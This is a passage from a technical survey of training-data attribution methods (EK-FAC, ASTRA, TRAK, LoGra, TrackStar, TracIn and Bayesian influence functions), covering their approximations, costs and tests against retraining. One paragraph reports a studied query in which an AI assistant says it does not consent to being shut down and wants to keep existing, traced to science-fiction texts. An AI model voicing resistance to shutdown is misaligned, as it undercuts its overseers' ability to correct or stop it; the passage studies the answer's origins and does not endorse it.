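The K-FAC factors record how often each input and each output gradient occurs, but not which ones occur together. Without damping, the true inverse scales a gradient on the last weight 1.5 times as much as an equal gradient on the first. K-FAC scales it 2.25 times as much, which could put two training examples in the wrong order. EK-FAC is exact in this example because its directions match those of the true curvature. In a real network they usually don't, and refitting the eigenvalues changes the scale along each direction but not the directions themselves.

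A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up more than a petabyte at four bytes each. EK-FAC instead stores two 4,096 × 4,096 tables of eigenvectors and one of eigenvalues, about 5 × 10⁷ numbers or 200 megabytes. That is still three times the size of the layer, and the ratio rises to 5.25 for layers with four times as many outputs as inputs, which are common in transformers.

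### What EK-FAC assumes

The first step assumes that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. The second assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients, and the refitted eigenvalues partly correct for this assumption.

EK-FAC needs a further assumption for transformers because they apply the same weights at every position in a text. The gradient for a text is therefore a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). The average squared size of this sum would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if their gradients were independent with zero mean, and with the square of that number if the gradients were identical. For a text of 512 tokens, the two estimates differ by a factor of 512. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the correct growth rate varies by direction, since grammatical roles may change from word to word while a topic persists through the whole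 text.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" computes the activation and gradient covariances, A and S, as if tokens were independent, but uses the summed gradient of the whole text to refit the eigenvalues. This makes the curvature along each of the approximation's eigenvectors correct on average, but still leaves out correlations between those directions.

They also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers and word embeddings as fixed. To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, they split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the connections between the blocks. On an 810-million-parameter model, this split only slightly lowered the correlation with scores from ordinary EK-FAC.

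### Searching the training data

Once the inverse takes little compute, most of the remaining compute goes to the gradients of the training texts. Calculating them for the whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

One was to filter the texts with TF-IDF, a search technique that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 highest-ranked texts for each query and computed influence only on those. But the filter removes any text that influenced the answer without sharing words with the query, and such texts are the most interesting ones for a study of generalisation.

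The other was to search unfiltered texts for many queries at once, computing each training gradient only once. This requires keeping all the query gradients in memory. They multiplied each layer's query gradient by the inverse curvature, then compressed the result to a rank-32 matrix, which takes 1/64 of the space for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer. On the largest model, the compression barely changed the scores.

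*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* estimates that, for most queries, scanning about 5 million random texts would turn up ten as influential as the top ten from the filtered set. The later experiments scanned at least 10 million texts of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. That is only a fraction of the corpus, so the searches probably missed some texts with higher scores than any reported.

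### More abstract matches in larger models

The team studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The queries were mostly answers from an AI assistant, and the team tried to explain the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. The assistant was a larger, fine-tuned model, whereas the four models had only been pretrained. The scores therefore concern how a pretrained model became able to give such an answer, and cannot explain why the assistant chose it.

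In one query, the assistant says that it does not consent to being shut down and that it wants to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the top 20 texts shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about a political coalition in Israel. For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew tells a computer named Hal that they have to leave. The second described a man near death in a desert.

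Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, one of the smallest model's top texts was a court case about elevator clips, while the largest model's top texts contained worked mathematics problems. For a binary search program with meaningless variable names, an influential text for the smallest model repeated the letters A, B and C, while one for the largest model was a binary search written in Java. On simple factual queries, even the smallest model's top texts often contained the fact.

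These comparisons depend on human judgement and on which examples the researchers chose. Before choosing, they removed texts whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because such texts often looked irrelevant. They didn't know whether the influence of these texts was real or an error in the method. Some of the examples they chose ranked second, third or fourth in influence. As a partial check, they asked crowdworkers to summarise the top texts for seven queries, and the crowdworkers found most of the texts relevant.

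A test across languages depends less on judgement. The researchers took the ten most influential English texts for a query, translated the query into Korean and Turkish, and measured the same texts' influence on the translations. That influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size.

Most scores were small. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely. For eight queries the researchers examined in detail on the largest model, no text scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1, which would make the answer about 10 per cent more likely. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If the scores are right, deleting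 one document would rarely change such an answer.

The researchers also found that influence depended heavily on word order. They invented a president, Zorald Pfaff, and asked which training sentences would help a model to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that gave his office before his name had high influence. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, to no more than that of a sentence with his name but not his office. They explain that a model relies mainly on its lower layers to process words it has already read and on its upper layers to predict new ones, so a small update to one set of layers does not carry over to the other. They add that a full training run might still connect the two orders through changes too nonlinear for an influence function to capture.

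### What the team validated

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF, the restrained adjustment of the trained model that influence functions approximate. The small-scale tests used two regression datasets, two sets of small black-and-white images, and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they chose 500 training examples at random, estimated their influence on one test example, and correlated the estimates with the PBRF. They repeated this for ten test examples.

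EK-FAC and LiSSA reached similar correlations on every task, and both did better than gradient dot products. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. The researchers repeated the comparison on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, and the methods ranked in the same order. At that size even the PBRF is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a long run of an ordinary optimiser.

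In a search of 100,000 texts with this model, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 texts for a query about how economists measure inflation contained words such as "measure", "inflation" or "consumer price index". The top 50 for gradient dot products included 10 such texts, and the highest-ranked text was about damaged cars.

The team did not compare any language model's scores with retraining, which they considered too computationally demanding and, following Bae and colleagues, the wrong comparison. They also did not run the PBRF test on any of the three larger models. The 52-billion-parameter results therefore rely on an approximation that the team had checked on a model one sixty-fourth the size, against the PBRF, which can itself differ from retraining.

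Researchers have since applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it through Kronfluence, a public software package, mostly with the default settings and again only on MLP layers. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses EK-FAC to study how models learn grammar. It treats the scores as a measure of how a trained model's grammatical preferences respond to giving a training sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining without that sentence would do.

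### Correcting EK-FAC's answer

If an influence score fails to predict the results of retraining, the cause could be EK-FAC's approximations or the influence formula itself. One can separate the two by computing the inverse Hessian-vector product more accurately and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ASTRA.

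ASTRA uses EK-FAC to guide an iterative solver. Write v for the query gradient, G for the Gauss-Newton matrix, Ĝ for its EK-FAC approximation, and t for the current estimate of (G + λI)⁻¹v. Each step replaces t with

t − α (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ [ (G + λI)t − v ],

where α is a step size. The expression in square brackets is the remaining error, and it is zero when t is correct. Starting from t = 0 with α = 1, the first step gives exactly EK-FAC's answer. Later steps use products with G itself, estimated from batches of training data, so they correct the errors that EK-FAC introduced. The cheap inverse in front of the brackets speeds up progress in directions where the curvature is low. An ordinary solver can take thousands of steps, but ASTRA usually needed fewer than 200. It is also easier to tune, because the same step size worked best on all four tasks where they compared training curves, while the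 best step size for the ordinary solver ranged from 0.01 to 1.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by retraining models. Their seven tasks ranged from predicting the strength of concrete with 896 training examples to fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on 4,656 sequences of Wikipedia text. For each task, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained between 10 and 100 models on each half, for a total of 1,000 models for GPT-2 and up to 10,000 for the smaller tasks. They then computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

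ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC on almost every task, reaching about 0.5 in many settings. Ensembling, which averages the scores from several models trained with different seeds, often raised it to about 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 photographs, where the LDS rose from 0.25 for EK-FAC to 0.6 for ASTRA with ensembling. Some of that gain probably comes from ensembling, since it also helped ASTRA elsewhere.

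Convolutional layers are hard for EK-FAC because they apply the same weights at every position in an image. The standard version of K-FAC for these layers assumes that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same across the image. Transformers also reuse weights across positions, so the poor result on ResNet-9 suggests that EK-FAC may also do poorly on language models. But the cases aren't equivalent, because Grosse and colleagues made different assumptions for text.

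Ensembling helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. This makes sense if EK-FAC's assumptions cause similar errors in every model, because averaging cancels only errors that vary from seed to seed. On one task, classifying pictures of clothing, ASTRA's advantage became much clearer only after ensembling. Wang and colleagues suggest that the approximate inverse limits accuracy in some settings, while in others the main limit is an assumption of the influence formula, such as that there is a single best set of parameters.

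Curvature errors therefore account for a substantial part of EK-FAC's failure to predict retraining, and possibly most of it for ResNet-9, but not all of it. Even with a nearly exact inverse and an ensemble, the LDS is 0.6, so much of the ranking is still wrong. Some of the remaining error comes from the formula's other assumptions, including additivity.

### Why low-curvature directions matter

Wang and colleagues also asked which parts of the inverse matter most. Iterative solvers converge first in high-curvature directions. Stopping a solver with step size α after J steps has approximately the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the added damping is 0.01, which suppresses directions whose curvature is well below that value. A researcher who stops the solver early may therefore blame the influence formula for errors caused by incomplete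 convergence.

To measure the effect, they grouped the directions by curvature, using EK-FAC's eigenvalues. The first group included only directions with curvature above 0.1, and each later group had a threshold ten times lower, down to 0.00001. They projected the solver's answer onto each group and computed the LDS, using two image datasets and a small damping of 0.0001. Keeping only high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. The LDS kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged, because the low-curvature ones were still improving. Low-curvature directions plausibly matter because few training examples constrain them, so removing one of those examples has a larger effect there.

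This makes the choice of damping important in large models. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, so a direction whose curvature is a hundredth of the average keeps about 9 per cent of its undamped contribution. The PBRF includes the same damping, so this reduction would not show up as an error in a comparison with the PBRF. It might in a retraining test, but Wang and colleagues ran theirs on no model larger than GPT-2.

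### Which approximation loses the most

ASTRA corrects all of EK-FAC's errors together. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, studied these errors separately, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and computed influence scores with five versions of the curvature matrix: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix with each layer treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

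They measured the curvature error by applying each approximate inverse to a training gradient, multiplying the result by the exact Hessian, and comparing it with the original gradient, which a perfect inverse would recover exactly. They also computed the LDS with about 5,000 retrained models per setting. More exact curvature generally gave a higher LDS, although the exact Hessian was only slightly better than the Gauss-Newton matrix in most cases.

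The table shows each step's percentage share of the total change between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. The network had eight layers of 16 units. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 | Error, 1,000 | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 100 | LDS loss, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4 | 3 | 0 | 72 | 19 | 5 |
| Separating the layers | 7 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 26 | 47 |
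| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30 | 27 | 51 | −2 | 30 | 9 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60 | 58 | 41 | 18 | 24 | 39 |

The last row is the part that EK-FAC's refitted eigenvalues recover. It was the largest source of curvature error after 10 and 100 epochs, and in most of the other networks that Hong and colleagues tried. Their abstract attributes most of the error and most of the lost attribution accuracy to this step, but their figures do not support the claim about attribution accuracy. Across all their settings, the step accounted for between 18 and 46 per cent of the LDS loss, so the steps that EK-FAC retains accounted for more than half.

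A small error in the matrix can also cause a large drop in LDS. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix produced 4 per cent of the curvature error but 72 per cent of the LDS loss. The two matrices differ by a term that shrinks as the network's predictions approach the training labels, so this loss had almost disappeared after 1,000 epochs. Language models never predict every next word correctly, so the term may remain important for them. ASTRA cannot correct this error because it also uses the Gauss-Newton matrix.

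Separating the layers accounted for a larger share of the LDS loss in deeper networks. After 100 epochs of training, its share was 9 per cent with a depth of one, 25 per cent with four and 26 per cent with eight. Large language models have dozens of layers, so this could be a serious problem for them. But Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that suggests the opposite. In networks with one hidden layer and random weights, the connections between blocks become relatively weaker as the number of possible outputs grows. A language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, whereas the digit classifiers had ten classes. Experiments on small classifiers cannot establish which effect dominates in a trained transformer.

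Some direct comparisons with exact curvature look much better. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which applies EK-FAC to models that handle both images and text, reports a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.9996 in small controlled tests. A cosine close to 1 means two vectors point in nearly the same direction. But the largest components dominate the cosine, so it can be high even when many small components are wrong. A retraining test can expose these errors if the small components affect the query.

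The value of refitting the eigenvalues may also depend on the rest of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC on GPT-2-type models after finding that the EK-FAC correction did not clearly improve attribution. They had compressed the gradients before fitting the curvature, and they judged the scores by whether the top texts contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. Their result does not contradict that of Hong and colleagues, who used full gradients and judged the scores by how well they predicted retraining.

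## TRAK and the cost of compressing gradients

EK-FAC compresses the curvature matrix but not the gradients, so a new batch of queries usually requires another pass over the training texts. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, also compresses the gradients, reducing each training example's gradient from millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand. A researcher can store these numbers and reuse them for later queries, and the curvature matrix becomes small enough to invert directly.

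### How TRAK turns a network into a logistic regression

Statisticians have had a good approximate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression since 1981. TRAK approximates a network by a logistic regression and then applies a version of that formula.

1. Choose the output to explain. For a classifier, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct label, f = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that label. If p is 0.9, the log-odds are log 9, or about 2.2. The usual training loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression. A task with a thousand classes becomes a single question of whether the network is right.
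2. Linearise the network. Near the trained weights θ*, replace f(z; θ) with f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*). This is a logistic regression in which each example's input is its gradient ∇f.
3. Project the gradients. Multiply each one by a matrix P of random numbers, with one row per parameter and k columns. The result, φ = Pᵀ∇f, has only k entries. A classic result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that this approximately preserves dot products if k is large enough.
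4. Apply the leave-one-out formula, which takes one Newton step from the trained weights towards the minimum without the example.
5. Average over M models, each trained on a random part of the data, typically half.
6. Optionally, set small scores to zero and move the others closer to zero by the same amount. This helped on tasks with many classes but not on those with two.

Before the last step, the score of training example zᵢ for query z is

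[ (1/M) Σₘ (1 − pᵢₘ) ] × [ (1/M) Σₘ φₘ(z)ᵀ (ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹ φₘ(zᵢ) ].

The subscript m indexes the models, pᵢₘ is the probability that model m gives to the correct label of zᵢ, and φₘ is a projected gradient from model m. The rows of Φₘ are the training examples' projected gradients, so ΦₘᵀΦₘ is a k × k matrix, which replaces the curvature matrix. A positive score means that including zᵢ in the training set should raise the query's log-odds.

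The factor 1 − p comes from the chain rule, because the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇f. If two examples have the same log-odds gradient, one that the network gets right with probability 0.99 therefore has one-fiftieth the weight of one it gets right with probability 0.5.

Park and colleagues tested each term on CIFAR-2, the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The full TRAK estimator had an LDS of 0.499. Removing the inverse matrix lowered the LDS to 0.056, and removing the factor 1 − p lowered it to 0.391. TRAK omits two parts of the original formula. Adding back the leverage correction made no difference, and weighting each example by p(1 − p) inside the matrix lowered the LDS to 0.403.

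### How much depends on the ensemble

The original comparison included datamodels, a sampling method that needs thousands of training runs. In the QNLI task, BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | TRAK models | TRAK LDS | Datamodel runs | Datamodel LDS | Influence function LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 0.162 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 0.199 | 0.037 |
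| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 0.344 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 0.145 | 0.037 |

In 2023 this was a large saving, although datamodels could overtake TRAK with still more runs. The influence function column understates what the influence formula can do, because Park and colleagues computed it with LiSSA for the last layer only. The solver diverged or ran out of memory when they included more layers. TRAK restricted to last-layer features had an LDS of 0.195 on QNLI, almost the same as the 0.19 they report for the influence function. With gradients from the whole network and 100 models, TRAK reached 0.589, so much of its advantage came from using every layer.

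TRAK's LDS depends heavily on how many models it averages over. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was 0.096 with one model and 0.516 with 100. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.271 with 20 models to 0.413 with 100. Averaging reduces the noise from random starting weights, data order, and the random projection, which Vary and colleagues list as a separate source of noise.

Few developers can pretrain a large language model five times, let alone a hundred. Park and colleagues tested ensembles that need less training. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints saved during five runs did nearly as well as 100 separate runs, with an LDS of 0.329 against 0.355. Stopping each run early also saved computation, but the LDS fell from 0.308 after 25 epochs to 0.204 after five. They report no result for checkpoints from a single run, the only kind available for most large models.

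### Where the errors come from

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) derived how much error each approximation adds. They considered two extreme cases, a related one in which the query is the training example itself and an unrelated one in which the query is independent of the training data. The table gives the sizes they derived, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of parameters, and ‖β‖ is the length of the true parameter vector, which they expect to be much larger than 1.

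| Quantity | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | ‖β‖² / n | ‖β‖ / n |
| Error from linearisation | ‖β‖² / n | ‖β‖ / n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | ‖β‖² / n^1.5 | ‖β‖ / n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (‖β‖² / n) × (k/d) | (‖β‖ / n) × √(k/d) |

The leave-one-out formula adds an error smaller than the effect by a factor of about √n, or a thousand for a million examples. The linearisation error can be as large as the effect, so a TRAK score does not reliably estimate the effect's size. But related examples still score about ‖β‖ times as high as unrelated ones, so the most influential examples can stay near the top of the ranking.

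Projection can remove this gap because it shrinks related scores faster than unrelated ones. If we leave out the factor 1 − p and use one model to score all n training examples against each other, the resulting n × n matrix equals its own square, and its diagonal sums to k. An example's average score for itself is therefore k/n, while its typical score for another example is about √k/n. With 10,000 examples and k = 100, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Cutting k to 25 lowers them to 0.0025 and 0.0005, so the ratio falls from 10 to 5.

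Tong and colleagues also simulated a three-class problem with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of scores among related examples by the 95th percentile among unrelated ones. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap.

| Quantity | Related, 5th percentile | Unrelated, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
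| After the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| After projection, k = 150 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| After projection, k = 100 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| After projection, k = 50 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| After projection, k = 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearisation inflated these values by 60 to 80 per cent but barely changed the ratio. Projection to a quarter of the original dimensions made the groups overlap. According to the theory, k must be much larger than d/‖β‖² to keep the groups separate.

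Removal tests on real networks also show that TRAK can find influential examples even when its full ranking is poor. Park and colleagues trained a CLIP model, which matches images with captions, then retrained it without the 400 examples that TRAK ranked highest for a given image and caption. The similarity between that image and caption fell by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 nearest neighbours. In a test on a small language model, they removed about 18,000 of 1.56 million fine-tuning texts, chosen for their influence on 50 facts. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34 per cent when they removed texts selected using TRAK, and by 10 per cent when they removed a similar number selected by a word-matching search. The CLIP test used 100 models and the language test used ten, so neither shows how well TRAK would work with a single model.

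### Why the theory may not carry over to large networks

The main proofs assume that there are fewer parameters than training examples and that training reaches a minimum with well-behaved curvature. Large networks usually have more parameters than examples. In Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, for instance, the model had 124 million parameters and the dataset had 4,656 texts.

In that regime, k can be too large as well as too small. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has rank at most n, so it has no inverse when k is greater than n. When k equals n, the table of scores in the calculation above becomes the identity matrix. Each training example then scores 1 for itself and 0 for all the others, so the scores don't show how the examples affect each other. A smaller projection prevents this. Park and colleagues found that raising k on CIFAR-2 first raised the LDS and then lowered it, and they suggest that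 a small projection acts as regularisation. The best k was higher when they averaged over more models.

Tong and colleagues give only a preliminary analysis of networks with more parameters than examples. Their CIFAR-10 experiments also showed that small projections can weaken the ranking, which gives their warning some support beyond the proofs. But a developer can't use their formula to choose k, because nobody knows ‖β‖ for a language model and gradients are compressed far more in practice than in the simulation. Vary and colleagues projected GPT-2's gradients to 2,048 dimensions, about one for every 60,000 parameters, while the smallest projection in the simulation kept one for every ten.

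### LoGra projects each layer in two parts

For a model with 8 billion parameters and k of about 4,000, the random matrix P would take up 128 terabytes. Park and colleagues avoided storing it by generating its entries on the GPU as needed, but multiplying by it still takes more computation than calculating the gradient. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced LoGra, a projection that takes less computation.

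Like EK-FAC, LoGra uses the fact that one token's gradient for a linear layer is the product of the layer's input a and its output gradient g. It shrinks a and g separately with two small matrices before multiplying them, so it never has to build the full gradient. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and LoGra shrinks a and g to 64 numbers each, the result has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The two matrices hold about 524,000 numbers in total, whereas a single matrix that projected the full gradient to the same size would hold 69 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte.

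If the small matrices are random, this saving comes with more noise. Projecting one token's full gradient to 4,096 random dimensions gives a typical error of about 2 per cent in its squared length. Shrinking each side to 64 dimensions instead gives errors of about 18 per cent in the squared length of each factor and about 25 per cent in their product. Some of this error cancels in sums over many tokens and layers.

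Choe and colleagues also tried keeping the directions with the highest curvature according to K-FAC, instead of drawing directions at random. They argue that damping already reduces the contribution of low-curvature directions, so dropping them has a similar effect. This leaves open whether the dropped directions matter. When Wang and colleagues kept only high-curvature directions in their tests of ASTRA, the LDS fell considerably, so this version of LoGra may discard information needed to predict retraining.

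On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of a billion tokens, LoGra had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory. Choe and colleagues tested its accuracy by retraining small models and found it competitive with more computationally demanding methods. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they judged LoGra by how closely the training texts it ranked highest resembled the model's output, so its fidelity at that size is much less well established than its speed.

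### TrackStar rescales the gradients

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied the same kind of two-sided projection to an entire pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, the reduced gradients would take up about 48 terabytes, compared with almost 6 exabytes for the full gradients.

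TrackStar first computes

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

for each training passage and each query, then scores the passage by the cosine between the two vectors. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss, P is the random projection, and V and R are corrections for scale.

V contains the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights during training) already estimates. Dividing by √V prevents a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score. Both vectors in the comparison are divided by √V, so the combined effect is to divide by V, which amounts to inverting only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. TrackStar divides before the projection because P mixes all the parameters together, and after that they can't be corrected individually.

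R is similar to TRAK's matrix ΦᵀΦ, but Chang and colleagues mix in gradients from the queries:

R = λ R_query + (1 − λ) R_train.

They set λ to 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the dataset. They wrote their queries from templates for 97 types of relation, such as "is located in the following country". Without the mixing, many top passages merely resembled the template. The query term reduces the weight of what the queries have in common. This improves the search, but the term is not part of the derivation of the influence function, where the curvature comes from the training loss alone. A TrackStar score is therefore further than a TRAK score from predicting the effect of retraining.

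TrackStar also uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the log-odds. For a text with many tokens, TRAK adds up the log-odds gradients and applies one factor of 1 − p to the whole text. But a token's log-odds gradient is its loss gradient divided by −(1 − p), which makes it 100 times as large as the loss gradient for a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, and twice as large for a token at 0.5. Easy tokens can then dominate the sum. Chang and colleagues blame the use of log-odds gradients, along with the lack of normalisation, for TRAK's near-total failure when they used it to search 19.6 million sentences for the sources of facts.

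### What normalisation gives up

The cosine ignores the length of each gradient. Suppose the query's corrected gradient has length 1 and two training texts have the following values.

| Text | Gradient length | Cosine with the query | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the dot products are right, removing A would change the query five times as much as removing B, yet the cosine ranks B first. Chang and colleagues normalise because texts with very large gradients otherwise appear near the top for many unrelated queries. Ranking by cosine puts first the text that would change the query most for a given change in the model's overall loss. This helps find texts specific to a query, but someone deciding what to delete needs to know the total effect.

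Adding cosines for a group of texts causes a similar error. B makes up two thirds of the sum of A's and B's cosines but only a sixth of the sum of their dot products. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient doesn't change the ranking for one query, but it removes the units. An EK-FAC score can estimate a change in log-probability, but a cosine of 1 means only that two gradients point in the same direction.

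This may be part of the reason for TrackStar's low LDS in *Bergson*, since LDS adds up the scores of all the texts in a subset. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 400 retrained models, TrackStar had an LDS of 0.184 and EK-FAC had 0.257. *Bergson* describes the result as consistent with TrackStar's compression, which kept 1,024 numbers per module, while EK-FAC used full gradients. But the two methods also differ in normalisation and in their curvature matrices, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

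A developer could store each text's gradient length as one extra number and multiply it back in when estimating the effect of a deletion. This would restore the dot product but not remove the errors from the projection and the mixed matrix R, so the developer would still have to calibrate the scores against some actual retraining.

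## Gradient similarity and other estimators without a curvature matrix

EK-FAC and TRAK both need to invert a curvature matrix, but other estimators avoid building one. The simplest multiply gradients together and ignore curvature. Some change the trained weights slightly and record how the losses change, while others compare the network's internal activations without using training gradients.

### Adding up gradient products during training

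*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which divides the fall in the query's loss during training among the training examples. When each training step uses one example, TracIn assigns the step's change in the query's loss to that example. An example's score is the sum of these changes over all the steps that used it, so the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the loss.

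Measuring this directly would require choosing the queries before training. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use an approximation. A step with learning rate η on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which lowers the query's loss by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. Instead of storing the weights after every step, they use a few saved checkpoints:

score(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ),

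where q is the query, θᵢ are the weights at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate at that point. On a small MNIST network, the first-order prediction for a single step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. Real training uses batches of examples and usually a more complicated optimiser, so Hammoudeh and Lowd call the assumptions behind the exact version unrealistic.

With one checkpoint and no learning rate, the score reduces to gradient similarity. Most people use the final checkpoint because it is often the only one available, but Pruthi and colleagues warn that this can give noisy scores, since gradients are tiny once training has converged. In their MNIST test, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did.

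TracIn does not predict the effect of removing a training example, because later steps can undo or amplify an earlier one. Suppose a single weight θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². A step on 8 moves θ to 4, and a step on 0 then moves it back to 2. If the query is the value of θ, TracIn assigns a change of 4 to the number 8, but skipping that step would have lowered the final value by only 2.

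TracIn does not estimate the effect of removing an example, which Pruthi and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives each copy of a duplicated example a share of the influence even when deleting one copy would change nothing. They tested the method by how well it finds wrong labels, not by retraining with examples left out. They mislabelled a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, then ranked images by their estimated influence on their own loss. Checking the top 20 per cent found more than 80 per cent of the errors with TracIn and less than half with influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer.

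### How ignoring curvature reverses a ranking

Consider a model with two parameters. The training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). The last column divides each component of the example's gradient by the curvature before taking the dot product, as the influence formula does. It omits the factor 1/N, which doesn't affect the order.

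| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, −2) | 6 | 0.51 | −2 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.71 | 4 |
| C | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 2.5 |

The dot product ranks the examples A, C, B, while the influence formula ranks them B, C, A. Example A has a large gradient along the first parameter, but the other training data tightly constrain that parameter. A's smaller gradient along the second parameter has more effect, in the opposite direction, so A's score also changes sign.

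Cosine similarity moves A from first place to last because it doesn't depend on the length of the gradient. Normalising gradients reduces the bias towards examples with large gradients, as it does in TrackStar. Pruthi and colleagues handled that bias by filtering out misclassified training examples. But cosine similarity still ranks C above B, because normalising a gradient doesn't correct for curvature.

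Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that gradient similarity measures a different kind of influence. It is a first-order estimate of how one more step of gradient descent on the example would affect the query. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that gradient similarity predicts the effects of short further training well. Li and colleagues tested how much the difference matters by training a logistic regression model on clothing images, where they could compute the curvature accurately. The ranking of examples by the effect of one step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse Hessian. Five steps gave almost the same ranking as one.

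### Sampling around the trained weights

Another way to take account of curvature is to shake the trained weights slightly and see which losses rise and fall together. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, developed a version of this idea for large networks. In place of a single set of trained weights θ̂, they consider a distribution in which weights w have a probability proportional to

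exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ ℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − θ̂‖²).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, βᵢ is the example's weight, normally 1, and γ sets how strongly the distribution stays near θ̂. Differentiating the average of a query f with respect to βᵢ gives −Cov(ℓᵢ, f). Removing the example lowers βᵢ from 1 to 0, so the first-order prediction is

change in average f ≈ Cov(ℓᵢ(w), f(w)).

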